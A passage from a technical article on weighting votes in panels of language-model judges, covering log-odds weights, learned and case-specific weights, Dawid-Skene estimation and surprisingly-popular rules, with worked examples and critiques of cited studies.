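**Questions of unequal difficulty.** The theorem also assumes conditional independence, but members often fail together because some questions are harder than others. *Beyond Majority Voting* relaxes the assumption with a model in which each member has an ability score and an easier question multiplies everyone's ability by the same number. Multiplying all the weights by the same number never changes the winner, so the ability scores are the best weights for every question, and the designer doesn't need to know which questions are hard. The model doesn't cover misleading questions, on which normally good members do worse than chance.

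### When the expert should decide alone

*Beyond Majority Voting* also states that, if every member is at least as good as chance, an expert should decide alone when its weight is at least as large as the weights of all the others combined. Even if the laypeople unanimously choose a different answer, they are then no more likely to be right than the expert.

The expert in the example does not meet this condition, because 2.20 is less than 2.54. To outweigh three laypeople who are each right 70% of the time, an expert needs odds of being right of at least $(7/3)^3$, or 12.7 to 1, which is an accuracy of 92.7%. A fourth such layperson raises the threshold to 96.7%. With four possible answers and three laypeople, the threshold is 99.1%, provided that wrong votes do spread evenly across the wrong answers.

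The threshold is lower when the laypeople are less accurate. With three who are right 60% of the time, an expert needs to be right only 77.1% of the time, so the newspaper in the tap-water example would do better to ask its 90% model alone. The model's weight of 4, against 1 for each of the others, was therefore a good choice if the others were right 60% of the time, but slightly too high if they were right 70% of the time.

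A small change in one member's accuracy can change which voting rule is best. Shapley and Grofman describe a panel whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best member should decide alone, because a majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time. The weights change gradually, but this affects the verdicts only when it changes which groups of members can win a vote.

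### What happens when accuracy is misjudged

In practice, someone has to estimate the members' accuracy. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) studies panels in which several raters each estimate every member's accuracy and convert the estimates into log-odds weights, which the panel then averages. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, so the correct weight is 2.20. If one rater estimates 80% and another 95%, their weights are 1.39 and 2.94. The average is 2.17, close to the correct weight even though both raters are well off.

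Averaging these weights is the same as taking the geometric mean of the raters' odds. Abramowitz and Mattei show that if this mean differs from a member's true odds by a factor $a$, the member's weight is wrong by $\log a$. For example, doubling the expert's odds from 9 to 18 adds 0.69 to its weight.

An error in a weight affects the verdict only if it changes which groups of members can outvote the others. Game theorists call these groups *winning coalitions*. In the four-member example with two possible answers, many estimates of the expert's accuracy produce the same winning coalitions if the laypeople's weights are correct.

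| Estimated accuracy of the expert | Resulting rule | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to just under 70% | The majority of the laypeople decides | 78.4% |
| Exactly 70% | Equal votes, with a coin toss for ties | 84.7% |
| Between 70% and 92.7% | Only all three laypeople together can overrule the expert | 91.0% |
| Above 92.7% | The expert decides alone | 90.0% |

Any estimate of the expert's accuracy between 70% and 92.7% works as well as the correct one. An estimate above this range lowers the panel's accuracy by at most one point, because the panel then follows the expert. If the estimate is below the range, the laypeople decide, and accuracy can fall by more than 12 points. When a designer is confident that one member is much better than the rest but unsure by how much, it is therefore safer to give that member too much weight than too little.

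Abramowitz and Mattei give a similar example with members who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best member should decide alone, and equal votes would lower accuracy from 90% to 82%. If a rater who is right only 60% of the time judges the members by how often they agree with the rater, the best member gets a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. The other weights shrink by a similar proportion, to 0.08 for the 60% members and 0.16 for the 70% member, and the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. Accuracy falls so little because the other four overrule the best member only when they all agree, and in those cases they are right almost half the time.

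Errors in the weights matter less in small panels because only a few different voting rules are possible. According to *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules*, four families of rules cover every rule that could be best for a panel of fewer than six members. Larger panels contain more groups whose combined weight could wrongly fall above or below the threshold for winning the vote.

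Accuracies close to 100% need more care because the weight has no upper limit. Berend and Kontorovich note that a member who made no errors in a test would get an infinite weight. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* avoids this by keeping accuracy estimates between 2% and 98%, which keeps weights on a yes-or-no question between -3.89 and 3.89.

Members with less than 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question have negative weights, so a vote for one answer counts in favour of the other. In simulations with five panel members, Abramowitz and Mattei found that forbidding negative weights moderately reduced accuracy. Forbidding them is still the more cautious choice for language models, since a model that does badly on one set of questions may do well on the next, and a negative weight would then count its correct answers as votes for the wrong one.

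### Simpler weights

A common shortcut is to use accuracy itself as the weight. The expert then gets 0.9 and each layperson 0.7, which hardly differs from equal votes. In the four-member panel, this happens to reach the same 91.0% accuracy as log-odds weights, because the expert's small advantage is enough to settle two-two splits.

With a fourth layperson on the panel, log-odds weights let the expert and one layperson outweigh the other three by 3.04 to 2.54, and the panel is right 91.7% of the time. If the weights are instead the members' accuracies, 0.9 and 0.7, the same two lose by 1.6 to 2.1. The verdict is then always the same as in an unweighted majority vote, and the panel's accuracy falls to 89.0%, one percentage point below that of the expert alone.

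Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from each member's accuracy gives better proportions. The weights become 0.4 and 0.2, so the expert counts twice as much as a layperson, compared with 2.6 times under the log-odds rule. Berend and Kontorovich suggest this version for members whose accuracy is estimated from only a few cases, because it never produces an infinite weight. But it undervalues outstanding members. An expert who is right 99% of the time counts only 2.5 times as much as a 70% layperson, compared with 5.4 times under the log-odds rule.

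Softmax is a poor way to scale log-odds weights, because it undoes the logarithm and leaves weights proportional to the odds, which are 9 for the expert and 2.33 for each layperson. The expert then holds 56% of the total weight, so the laypeople can never outvote the expert. Dividing each log-odds weight by their total is enough to make them sum to one, and gives the expert 0.46 and each layperson 0.18.

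How much weighting improves on equal votes depends on how much the members differ in accuracy. If they are all equally accurate, majority vote is the best rule. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, for members only slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights grows with the variance of their accuracies. The result compares upper limits on the two error rates rather than the error rates themselves, but it agrees with the examples above.

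The advantage also tends to shrink as panels grow. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) reports from work in progress that optimal weights do not substantially improve on majority vote in large groups. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) seems to conflict with this. It finds that, under certain assumptions about how expertise is distributed, letting the best member decide is far more likely to be optimal than majority vote, especially in large panels.

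Both can be right, because a rule that is never the best can still be nearly as accurate as the best one. With one 90% expert and 20 laypeople at 70%, log-odds weights give 98.4% accuracy, majority vote 98.0% and the expert alone 90%. The first two figures assume that the laypeople make independent mistakes, which is unlikely when they are language models.

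## Learning weights from cases with known answers

A designer rarely knows a member's true accuracy, so they have to estimate it from cases with known answers. The designer learns only the weights and keeps the members fixed, whereas training in the rumour network shaped the members and the weight matrices together. "Expert" again means a member with higher measured accuracy.

More complex methods can account for members that tend to err on the same cases, or for a member that is better on some cases than on others. These methods have more parameters to estimate, so they need more cases with known answers.

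### Measured accuracy with smoothing

The simplest method counts each member's right and wrong answers and puts the measured accuracy into the log-odds formula. Because a member without errors would get an infinite weight, the designer first adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record, a correction known as *smoothing*. If member $i$ got $k_i$ of $n_i$ cases right, its weight is

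$$w_i = \log \frac{k_i + 1}{n_i - k_i + 1}$$

A member that got all five of its cases right has a weight of 1.79, less than the 2.04 of a member that got 45 of 50 right.

These weights still depend on luck. The standard error of a log-odds weight is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(w_i) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i \, p_i (1 - p_i)}}$$

The standard error of a judge's log-odds weight is approximately the standard error of the measured accuracy, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n_i}$, multiplied by the slope of the log-odds curve, $1/(p_i(1-p_i))$. For a 90% expert with 50 cases, it is 0.47. That expert would make about five errors, and a sixth would lower the weight from 2.20 to 1.99 before smoothing.

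In the panel of one 90% expert and three 70% laypeople, the laypeople's combined weight should exceed the expert's by 0.34. With 50 cases per member, the standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{0.47^2 + 3 \times 0.31^2}$, or 0.71, about twice the difference. The table assumes independent errors and normally distributed sampling error in the weights.

| Answered cases per member | Standard error of the difference | Chance of wrongly letting the expert outweigh all three laypeople | Average accuracy of the panel |
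|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 31% | 90.3% |
| 200 | 0.36 | 17% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.5% | 91.0% |

The designer gets this comparison wrong about 30% of the time with 50 cases and 1–2% of the time with 1,000. This mistake lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, because the panel then follows the expert. Accuracy falls more when two laypeople wrongly outweigh the expert and the third layperson, but this is rarer. With 50 cases, the chance is about 3% for any given pair. Together, the two mistakes remove about two-thirds of the panel's small advantage over the expert.

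### Regression on the members' votes

The log-odds formula sets each member's weight separately, so it can go badly wrong when members share errors. Suppose the three laypeople are copies of one model and always vote the same way. The formula still gives them a combined weight of 2.54, which is enough to overrule the expert whenever they disagree with it, so the panel is right only 70% of the time.

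*Stacking* avoids this by fitting a regression to all the members' votes at once. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = b_0 + b_1 v_1 + \cdots + b_n v_n$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if member $i$ votes "true" and −1 if it votes "false", and $b_0$ allows for one answer being more common. The fitted $b_i$ are the aggregation weights. If the members are independent and equally accurate on true and false claims, the weights approach the log-odds weights as the number of cases grows. If three members are copies of one another, their weights add up to the weight one of them would get alone.

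With few cases, the regression also fits accidental patterns, such as two members that happened to fail together twice. A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls the weights towards a simpler pattern. To pull them towards equality, the designer adds a penalty to the quantity that the regression minimises:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average weight. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary stacking, and as $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches majority vote.

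A simpler version moves each log-odds weight halfway towards the average. In the example panel, the correct weights become 1.69 for the expert and 1.02 for each layperson, and give the same verdicts as before. When the weights are estimated from 50 cases, halving the differences almost eliminates the mistake of letting the expert outweigh all three laypeople, and raises the panel's average accuracy from 90.3% to 90.6%.

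The same amount of shrinkage would be harmful, however, if the expert were right 99% of the time. The expert should then decide alone, but under the shrunken weights three unanimous laypeople outvote the expert by 3.95 to 3.19, and accuracy falls to 96.7%. The designer should therefore choose the amount of shrinkage by *cross-validation*, repeatedly fitting the weights on part of the cases and testing them on the rest.

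### Why equal weights are hard to beat in forecasting

Psychologists and economists have often found that a plain average predicts better than fitted weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to use test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of students' previous universities to predict how professors would rate 111 graduate students. Predictions from regression weights correlated at 0.38 with the ratings when applied to new students. Standardising the three measures and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.48.

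According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to outperform equal weights. A panel of four would then need 60 to 80 cases, though the number also depends on how accurate the members are and how much their judgements overlap. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict survival, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Someone who consults a human expert might therefore ask for several specific judgements and combine them with a formula.

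Economists call the success of plain averages the *forecast combination puzzle*. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it by treating the weights themselves as uncertain. Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors are unrelated and have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If the first gets a weight that averages $w$ and is estimated from separate data, the variance of the combined forecast is

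$$w^2 \sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2 \sigma_2^2 + \mathrm{var}(w)\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$$

The last term is the error added by estimating the weight, and it is zero for fixed equal weights. If the variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weight is 0.6 and gives a variance of 0.600, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. Equal weights do better if the estimated weight is typically off by more than 0.1. If the variances are 1 and 9, the best weight is 0.9 and gives a variance of 0.9, compared with 2.5 for equal weights. The typical error would then have to exceed 0.4 for equal weights to do better.

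Fitted weights are worth using when members differ a lot in accuracy or when there are many answered cases. In a panel of three members who are each right 70% of the time, weights estimated from 50 cases give one member more influence than the other two combined about one time in six. This lowers the panel's average accuracy from 78.4% with equal votes to about 77.0%. In the expert panel, weights estimated from the same number of cases raise accuracy from 84.7% to 90.3%.

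Claeskens and colleagues also explain why ignoring the correlations between forecasters, as earlier researchers had recommended, can help. Estimating correlations makes the weights less stable, and the less accurate of two forecasters can get a negative weight. This happens, for example, when one forecaster's typical error is twice the other's and their errors correlate at more than 0.5. With few cases, separate log-odds weights may therefore do better than stacking, unless members overlap as heavily as the three copies above.

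Another reason plain averages do well is that conditions can change. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work showing that weights fitted to past data can do worse than a simple average after a sudden change in the process being forecast.

### Weights that change with the case

A panel member may deserve a large weight on short news reports and a small one on long scientific articles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built LLM Jury-on-Demand to predict such differences. Its ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score machine-written summaries and answers generated from retrieved documents. The criteria are *groundedness* (whether the source supports the text), *completeness* (whether the text leaves anything out) and relevance.

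For every case, the system first measures properties of the texts:

- their length, and how much shorter the output is than the source
- counts of particular words, such as names, numbers and long words
- measures of complexity, such as reading ease and variety of vocabulary
- *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and their similarity to topics such as finance, law and sport

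A separate model then predicts each judge's reliability on each task and criterion. To train it, the researchers labelled a judge's past score "good" if it fell within a set tolerance of the human score, and "bad" otherwise. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the probability of a "good" score from the text properties.

For a new case, the system selects the $K$ judges with the highest predicted reliabilities and averages their scores, weighted by those reliabilities. The researchers trained on 60% of the data, chose $K$ and the tolerances on another 20%, and tested on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits.

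The table shows *Kendall's tau*, which measures how closely a judge's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The static juries use all ten judges with the same weights for every case, and the best single judge is the one with the highest test score.

| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Best single judge | Plain average | Regression weights |
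|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answers, completeness | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Answers, groundedness | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Answers, relevance | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

In Li and colleagues' results, their system did worse on the groundedness of summaries than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all four of the static juries they tried, although they write that it had the highest average in all six categories. In the other five categories, it beat the best single judge by 0.02 to 0.05, except on the completeness of answers, where it led by 0.13.

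That large lead is the least convincing, because an answer's length is a clue to its correct score. No human had scored those answers for completeness, so the researchers deleted sentences from complete answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. Suppose one judge gives nearly everything top marks and another is harsh. The reliability model could learn to trust the first on long answers and the second on short ones, and the jury's scores would improve even if neither judge could recognise a missing fact. A baseline that predicted the correct score from the text properties alone would show how much of the gain comes from this, but the study does not include one.

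The forecasting puzzle also appears in the static juries. Regression weights beat a plain average by 0.07 on the groundedness of answers, where six judges scored between 0.51 and 0.63 and the other four scored 0.28 or less. They did worse than the average by 0.04 on completeness, where seven of the ten judges scored between 0.33 and 0.37. Too little data probably doesn't explain the loss, because there were more than 4,000 answers. Fitting the regression to predict scores rather than rankings may have contributed.

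Jury-on-Demand chooses judges without checking whether their verdicts agree. The supervised consensus engine in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, January 2026) also uses the members' answers. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each answer a question and explain their reasoning. The engine then predicts which answer is most likely to be correct.

Kallem trained several kinds of model on features of each answer. Two of these features are how similar the text is to the other panel models' answers and whether it belongs to the largest group of similar ones. The others are the answer's length and wording, the answering model's stated confidence, its past accuracy on that type of question, and Mistral's marks for the quality of the reasoning. The most accurate of the trained models was a *graph attention network*, which treats the answers as connected points and learns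 how much each should influence the others.

The tests covered school mathematics, science, everyday situations and common misconceptions, with 800 questions for training and validation and 200 for testing in each area. The network averaged 60.3% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the best single model in each area and 52.2% for majority vote. Plain logistic regression on the same features reached about 58.0%, which is about half of the network's gain over the best single model. The accuracy of a version built from decision trees fell from 59.1% to 54.0% without the measures of agreement, and to 55.3% without confidence and past accuracy.

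These results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Kallem reports statistically significant gains in all four areas, but the gain on everyday situations is 2.8 points, or five or six questions out of 200. A gain that small could be significant only if the engine almost never replaced a right answer from the best model with a wrong one. The misconceptions test, TruthfulQA, originally had only 817 questions, so a sample of 1,000 must contain repeats or questions from elsewhere. Repeats could have put the same question into both training and testing. In one of the paper's examples, most models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible with only three models.

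### Weights updated as answers arrive

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known soon after the panel decides, for instance when a customer reports whether a repair worked. The designer can then start with equal weights and add each result to the members' records. In their NeurIPS paper *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami (2025) propose two more sophisticated methods.

The first method gives every member an equal vote and gradually removes members. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each member, which narrows as results come in. When two members' ranges no longer overlap, the method calculates whether the panel would do better without the weaker member and any less accurate ones.

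The second method keeps every member and changes the weights. Before each case, it makes an optimistic estimate of each member's accuracy and searches for the weights that would give the panel the highest chance of being right. The search has to consider every combination of right and wrong votes, 512 for nine members and about a million for 20, so the method suits small panels.

Both methods have a guaranteed limit on *regret*, the total expected accuracy lost by not using the best voting rule from the start. For the method that changes weights, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. Four times as many cases at most about double the total loss, so the average loss per case approaches zero. For the elimination method, the limit grows more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of cases, but it is much higher if some members are almost equally accurate. Both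 guarantees compare the method with the best panel, whereas guarantees for older methods typically compare them only with the best single expert.

The guarantees require that members' accuracies stay the same over time and that the panel learns after each case which members were right. The square-root limit also needs a technical assumption about how errors in the estimated accuracies affect the vote. Without that assumption, the limit roughly doubles with each added member. Liu and Etesami state that the guarantees still hold if members share errors, because their methods use only each member's own accuracy. But they calculate the panel's accuracy as if the members were independent, so with shared errors the methods could settle on a rule that is not the best.

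Matching the best panel is of little use if that panel is no more accurate than its best member. On school mathematics problems, the best weighted vote of nine models was right 92.7% of the time, the same as the strongest model, phi-4, alone. The second-best model was right only 79.5% of the time, and the other seven less than half the time. On a test of common sense, the best panels of three and four models scored 81.0% and 80.7%, while in another run the best panel consisted of a single model, which scored 81.0%.

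Yes-or-no questions looked more promising. The best weights for nine models should have reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for phi-4 alone. But accuracy in the experiment was 67.5%, so using only phi-4 would have been more accurate over that period.

### How learned weights fail

**Weights fitted to the test set.** Reporting the best of many test results overstates a panel's accuracy, as it may have done for the rumour network. Suppose 20 sets of weights all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test cases, each result has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the highest of 20 unrelated results would be about five points too high. In practice, different sets of weights give many of the same verdicts, so the exaggeration is smaller, but it can still exceed the usual gain from weighting. The designer should fit the weights on one set of cases, choose settings such as $\lambda$ or $K$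 on a second, and use a third only once, for the final test.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests often cannot distinguish fitted weights from equal ones, because uncertainty about the underlying forecasts obscures the difference. If a test finds no clear difference, equal weights, or weights shrunk strongly toward equality, are the simpler choice unless the panel members differ widely in accuracy.

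Companies often update their models, and Kallem warns that a consensus engine must be retrained or adapted when its members change. Keeping the old weights lowers accuracy only if the update changes the best voting rule. If the expert's accuracy in the example panel drops from 90% to 80%, the old weights still give the best verdicts. If it drops to 60%, perhaps because the model starts answering in an unexpected format, the old weights give 72.1% accuracy, while a majority of the laypeople would give 78.4%.

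The safest approach is to use a fixed version of each model and, before switching versions, have the new one judge a few hundred stored cases with known answers. If results arrive continuously, the designer can also make older results count less. For example, multiplying all previous counts by 0.99 after each case makes a result from 100 cases ago count a little over a third as much as a new one. A smaller multiplier lets the weights adapt sooner but makes them less stable, since they are effectively estimated from fewer cases.

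A model that assigns weights by case may learn to recognise where a case came from rather than which judges are competent to assess it. In Jury-on-Demand's data on the completeness of summaries, two of the numbers derived from the embeddings were enough to separate Reddit posts, mostly about relationships, from the other texts. The human raters of the Reddit summaries had also used a different scale. A reliability model could therefore learn that a certain judge's scores match the raters' on Reddit posts without learning which summaries that judge assesses well.

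Li and colleagues tested this by training without one data source at a time and then testing on it. On the relevance of answers, Jury-on-Demand scored higher than the plain average and every individual judge on all three unseen sources. On the groundedness of summaries, it did so on three of four sources, but on the fourth it scored 0.63 against 0.68 for the plain average. Removing the embeddings lowered its score on the completeness of summaries only slightly, from 0.488 to 0.471. The system therefore seems to learn more than topics, although its advantage does not carry over to every new source.

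The consensus engine has had no such test. It relies on each model's past accuracy on the type of question at hand, which is unavailable for a new type. Kallem also built a network that weights the models by the question alone, which would have shown how much topic contributes, but left it out of the published accuracy comparison. A designer can easily run both checks by holding out a whole topic and by comparing the router with a fixed set of weights for each topic. If the fixed weights do just as well, the router is unnecessary.

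## Estimating weights without known answers

Known answers are often expensive to obtain, and for some tasks nobody has any. A designer can still cheaply ask a panel of models thousands of questions and record how often the members agree. If the members' errors are independent, the designer can work out how accurate each one is from the agreement rates alone. In this section, "expert" means a member whose votes suggest high accuracy, although nobody has checked.

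Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two laypeople are each right 70% of the time. The expert and a layperson agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases. The two laypeople agree in only 58%. To work backwards from agreement to accuracy, let $a_{ij}$ be the agreement rate of members $i$ and $j$, and let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is the accuracy of member $i$. Then $2a_{ij} - 1 = c_i c_j$, and with three members

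$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}$$

The expert's agreement rates give $\sqrt{0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16} = 0.8$, which is an accuracy of 90%.

Two members are too few for this calculation, because a pair that agrees 66% of the time could also be two members who are each right 78% of the time. Even with three, a panel with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as the one above, so the designer has to assume that most members do better than chance.

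### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The standard method comes from medicine, where doctors may record different things about the same patient and nobody knows which record is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates an *error table* for each member, which lists how often the member gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The table can describe a member that recognises nearly all false claims but rejects many true ones.

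The algorithm first estimates the answers, usually by majority vote, and uses these estimates to fill in the error tables. It then uses the tables to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates and tables barely change. In this example, three panel members judge ten claims.

| Claim | A | B | C | Majority | Chance that the claim is true after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
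| 1 | False | True | True | True | 43% |
| 2 | True | False | True | True | 77% |
| 3 and 4 | True | True | False | True | 86% |
| 5 | True | True | True | True | 92% |
| 6 and 7 | False | True | False | False | 29% |
| 8 and 9 | False | False | True | False | 18% |
| 10 | False | False | False | False | 11% |

The majority calls five claims true and five false. Member A voted "true" on four of the five claims the majority calls true and "false" on all five it calls false. Adding one imaginary vote of each kind, as in the smoothing described earlier, gives an estimate of 5/7 for A's chance of recognising a true claim and 6/7 for a false one. The same calculation gives B 5/7 and 4/7, and C 4/7 for both.

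The algorithm now judges each claim again. If $\pi_k$ is the share of cases whose correct answer is $k$, and $e_i(v_i \mid k)$ is the chance that member $i$ votes $v_i$ when $k$ is correct, then

$$P(k \mid v_1, \ldots, v_n) \propto \pi_k \prod_i e_i(v_i \mid k)$$

If claim 1 is true, the chance of its three votes is 2/7 × 5/7 × 4/7 = 40/343. If it is false, the chance is 6/7 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 54/343. Half of the claims currently count as true, so the probability that claim 1 is true is 40/94, or 43%. The verdict changes to "false", which matches A's vote, although the other two voted "true".

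In the next round, claim 1 counts as 0.43 of a true claim and 0.57 of a false one, which lowers its probability to 39%. A gained its influence by agreeing with the majority on nine claims out of ten, and the calculation doesn't check whether the majority was right.

Ten claims are far too few in practice. With four possible answers, each member's table contains 12 numbers to estimate. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for combining scores, reports that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many cases as the rival method to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold.

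The algorithm has a mixed record with language models. It beat majority vote in 46 of the 48 four-model comparisons in *Beyond Majority Voting*. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested it on panels of 11 to 20 small models and found it better than majority vote on three datasets and worse on three. On two datasets that ask which of two replies is better or safer, accuracy fell from about 70% to 55%, close to chance.

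### Surprisingly popular answers

Dawid-Skene can overrule a majority on a single claim, but only in favour of members who usually agree with the others. It is little help when a few people know something that most do not. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, because both groups were about equally sure.

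The proposed solution is to ask people for their answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who answered "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who answered "no" expected to be outnumbered. The average predicted share for "yes" was therefore higher than its actual share, which made "no" the *surprisingly popular* answer.

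To see why this should work, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know these two figures, but are unsure about the capital, will predict a share between them. The actual share is 60%, which is below their predictions even though it is a clear majority.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. In the art study, professionals tended to assume that an unfamiliar work was cheap. An average professional had a 30% chance of seeing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right about such works only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

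*Beyond Majority Voting* argues that this rule is worse than majority vote for language models. However, Rui Ai and colleagues calculate the predictions instead of asking the models for them. They use how often each model chooses a particular answer, given another model's answer, averaged over all questions.

They then propose an *inverse surprisingly popular* rule, which compares the votes for an answer with the number expected if the other members had all answered differently. On yes-or-no questions with shuffled labels, both rules reduce to simple weighted votes. A member's weight is its average rate of disagreement with the others under the surprisingly popular rule, and its average rate of agreement under the inverse rule.

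One of the paper's examples has two members who are always right and two who toss a coin. The reliable members agree with each other every time, and every other pair agrees half the time. The inverse rule therefore gives each reliable member a weight of 2/3 and each coin-tosser 1/2, while the surprisingly popular rule gives them 1/3 and 1/2. In a quarter of cases, both coin-tossers are wrong and the vote is tied. The inverse rule then gives the reliable members' answer, and the surprisingly popular rule gives the coin-tossers' answer. The inverse rule is always right, majority vote with random tie-breaking is right 87.5% of the time, and the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time.

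Ai and colleagues prove that, if errors are independent and no member is worse than chance, the correct answer has the largest expected lead under the inverse rule and the smallest under the surprisingly popular rule. They suggest that models are too capable to have the systematic biases that the original rule corrects in people, but the shared errors described earlier make this doubtful. A better explanation may be that average agreement rates contain no information about the question at hand. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that others will wrongly choose Philadelphia, and a model might be able to do the same if asked.

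The test results are also more mixed than the theory suggests. The surprisingly popular rule lost to majority vote in all 16 panels on MMLU, but won in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of choices between two chatbot replies. It may have won there because it adjusts for how often the members choose each option in general, which would correct a shared preference for option A.

### From agreement rates to weights

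The Optimal Weight formula needs each member's accuracy, which Ai and colleagues estimate from agreement in two ways. One method, OW-L, searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates. If members $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$ on questions with $K$ possible answers, they should agree with probability

$$x_i x_j + \frac{(1-x_i)(1-x_j)}{K-1}$$

The other method, OW-I, treats the inverse rule's verdicts as correct and counts how often each member matches them. This resembles a single round of Dawid-Skene with one accuracy per member instead of an error table.

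The table shows results for the four strongest models in the study: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. Both ways of estimating accuracy gave the same scores. The maternal-health task is to predict whether a woman will listen to her next automated health message for at least ten seconds, using data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | Maternal health |
|---|---|---|---|
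| Estimated weights | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.08% | 90.10% | 85.49% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The gains over majority vote are small but not due to chance. On MMLU, the estimated weights corrected 1,821 of the majority's errors and introduced 659 new ones. They did worse there than GPT-4o alone, and on the other two tasks they beat the best model by only about half a point. The paper does not consider the best model a fair baseline because identifying it requires known answers, but most people choosing among these four models would have guessed GPT-4o.

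Much of the gain over majority vote probably comes from breaking ties, which are common in a panel of four. The researchers examined the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two models chose the same wrong answer. Estimated weights scored 24.79% on these, compared with 17.23% for majority vote. The correct answer could have at most two votes, so majority vote could be right only when a two-two tie was broken in favour of the correct answer. If majority vote broke ties at random, about a third of the questions were such ties, and the estimated weights picked the correct answer in roughly 70% of them. The 13,886 questions account for about 1,050 of the 1,162 extra correct answers across MMLU. Letting GPT-4o settle every tie might have done as well, but the paper does not test this.

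Adding the four weaker models from the same companies lowered the scores of the estimated weights on all three tasks, for instance from 73.66% to 72.44% on UltraFeedback. The two estimation methods can also produce very different scores. In a maternal-health panel of Phi-4 and three weak models, OW-L scored 84.30% and OW-I 68.53%, compared with 70.10% for majority vote. OW-L had the same score in three other panels containing Phi-4, which suggests that it gave Phi-4 enough weight to determine the panel's answers by itself. Running both methods takes little compute, and a large difference between their weights is a good reason to obtain some known answers.

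The inverse rule did less well in a later comparison by other researchers. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, tested it with panels of 11 or 20 small models. Across six tasks with yes-or-no verdicts or choices between two replies, the rule beat majority vote on three, tied on two and lost on one. It was slightly worse on all six tasks that asked for a numerical score, though it was not designed for these.

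### Members that score one another

Members can also assess each other's answers directly. In *WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026), some models are *solvers*, which answer a question and explain their reasoning. Others are *reflectors*, which give each solution 2 points if they think it is correct, 1 if they are unsure and 0 if they think it is wrong. The same model can do both jobs, in which case it also scores its own work.

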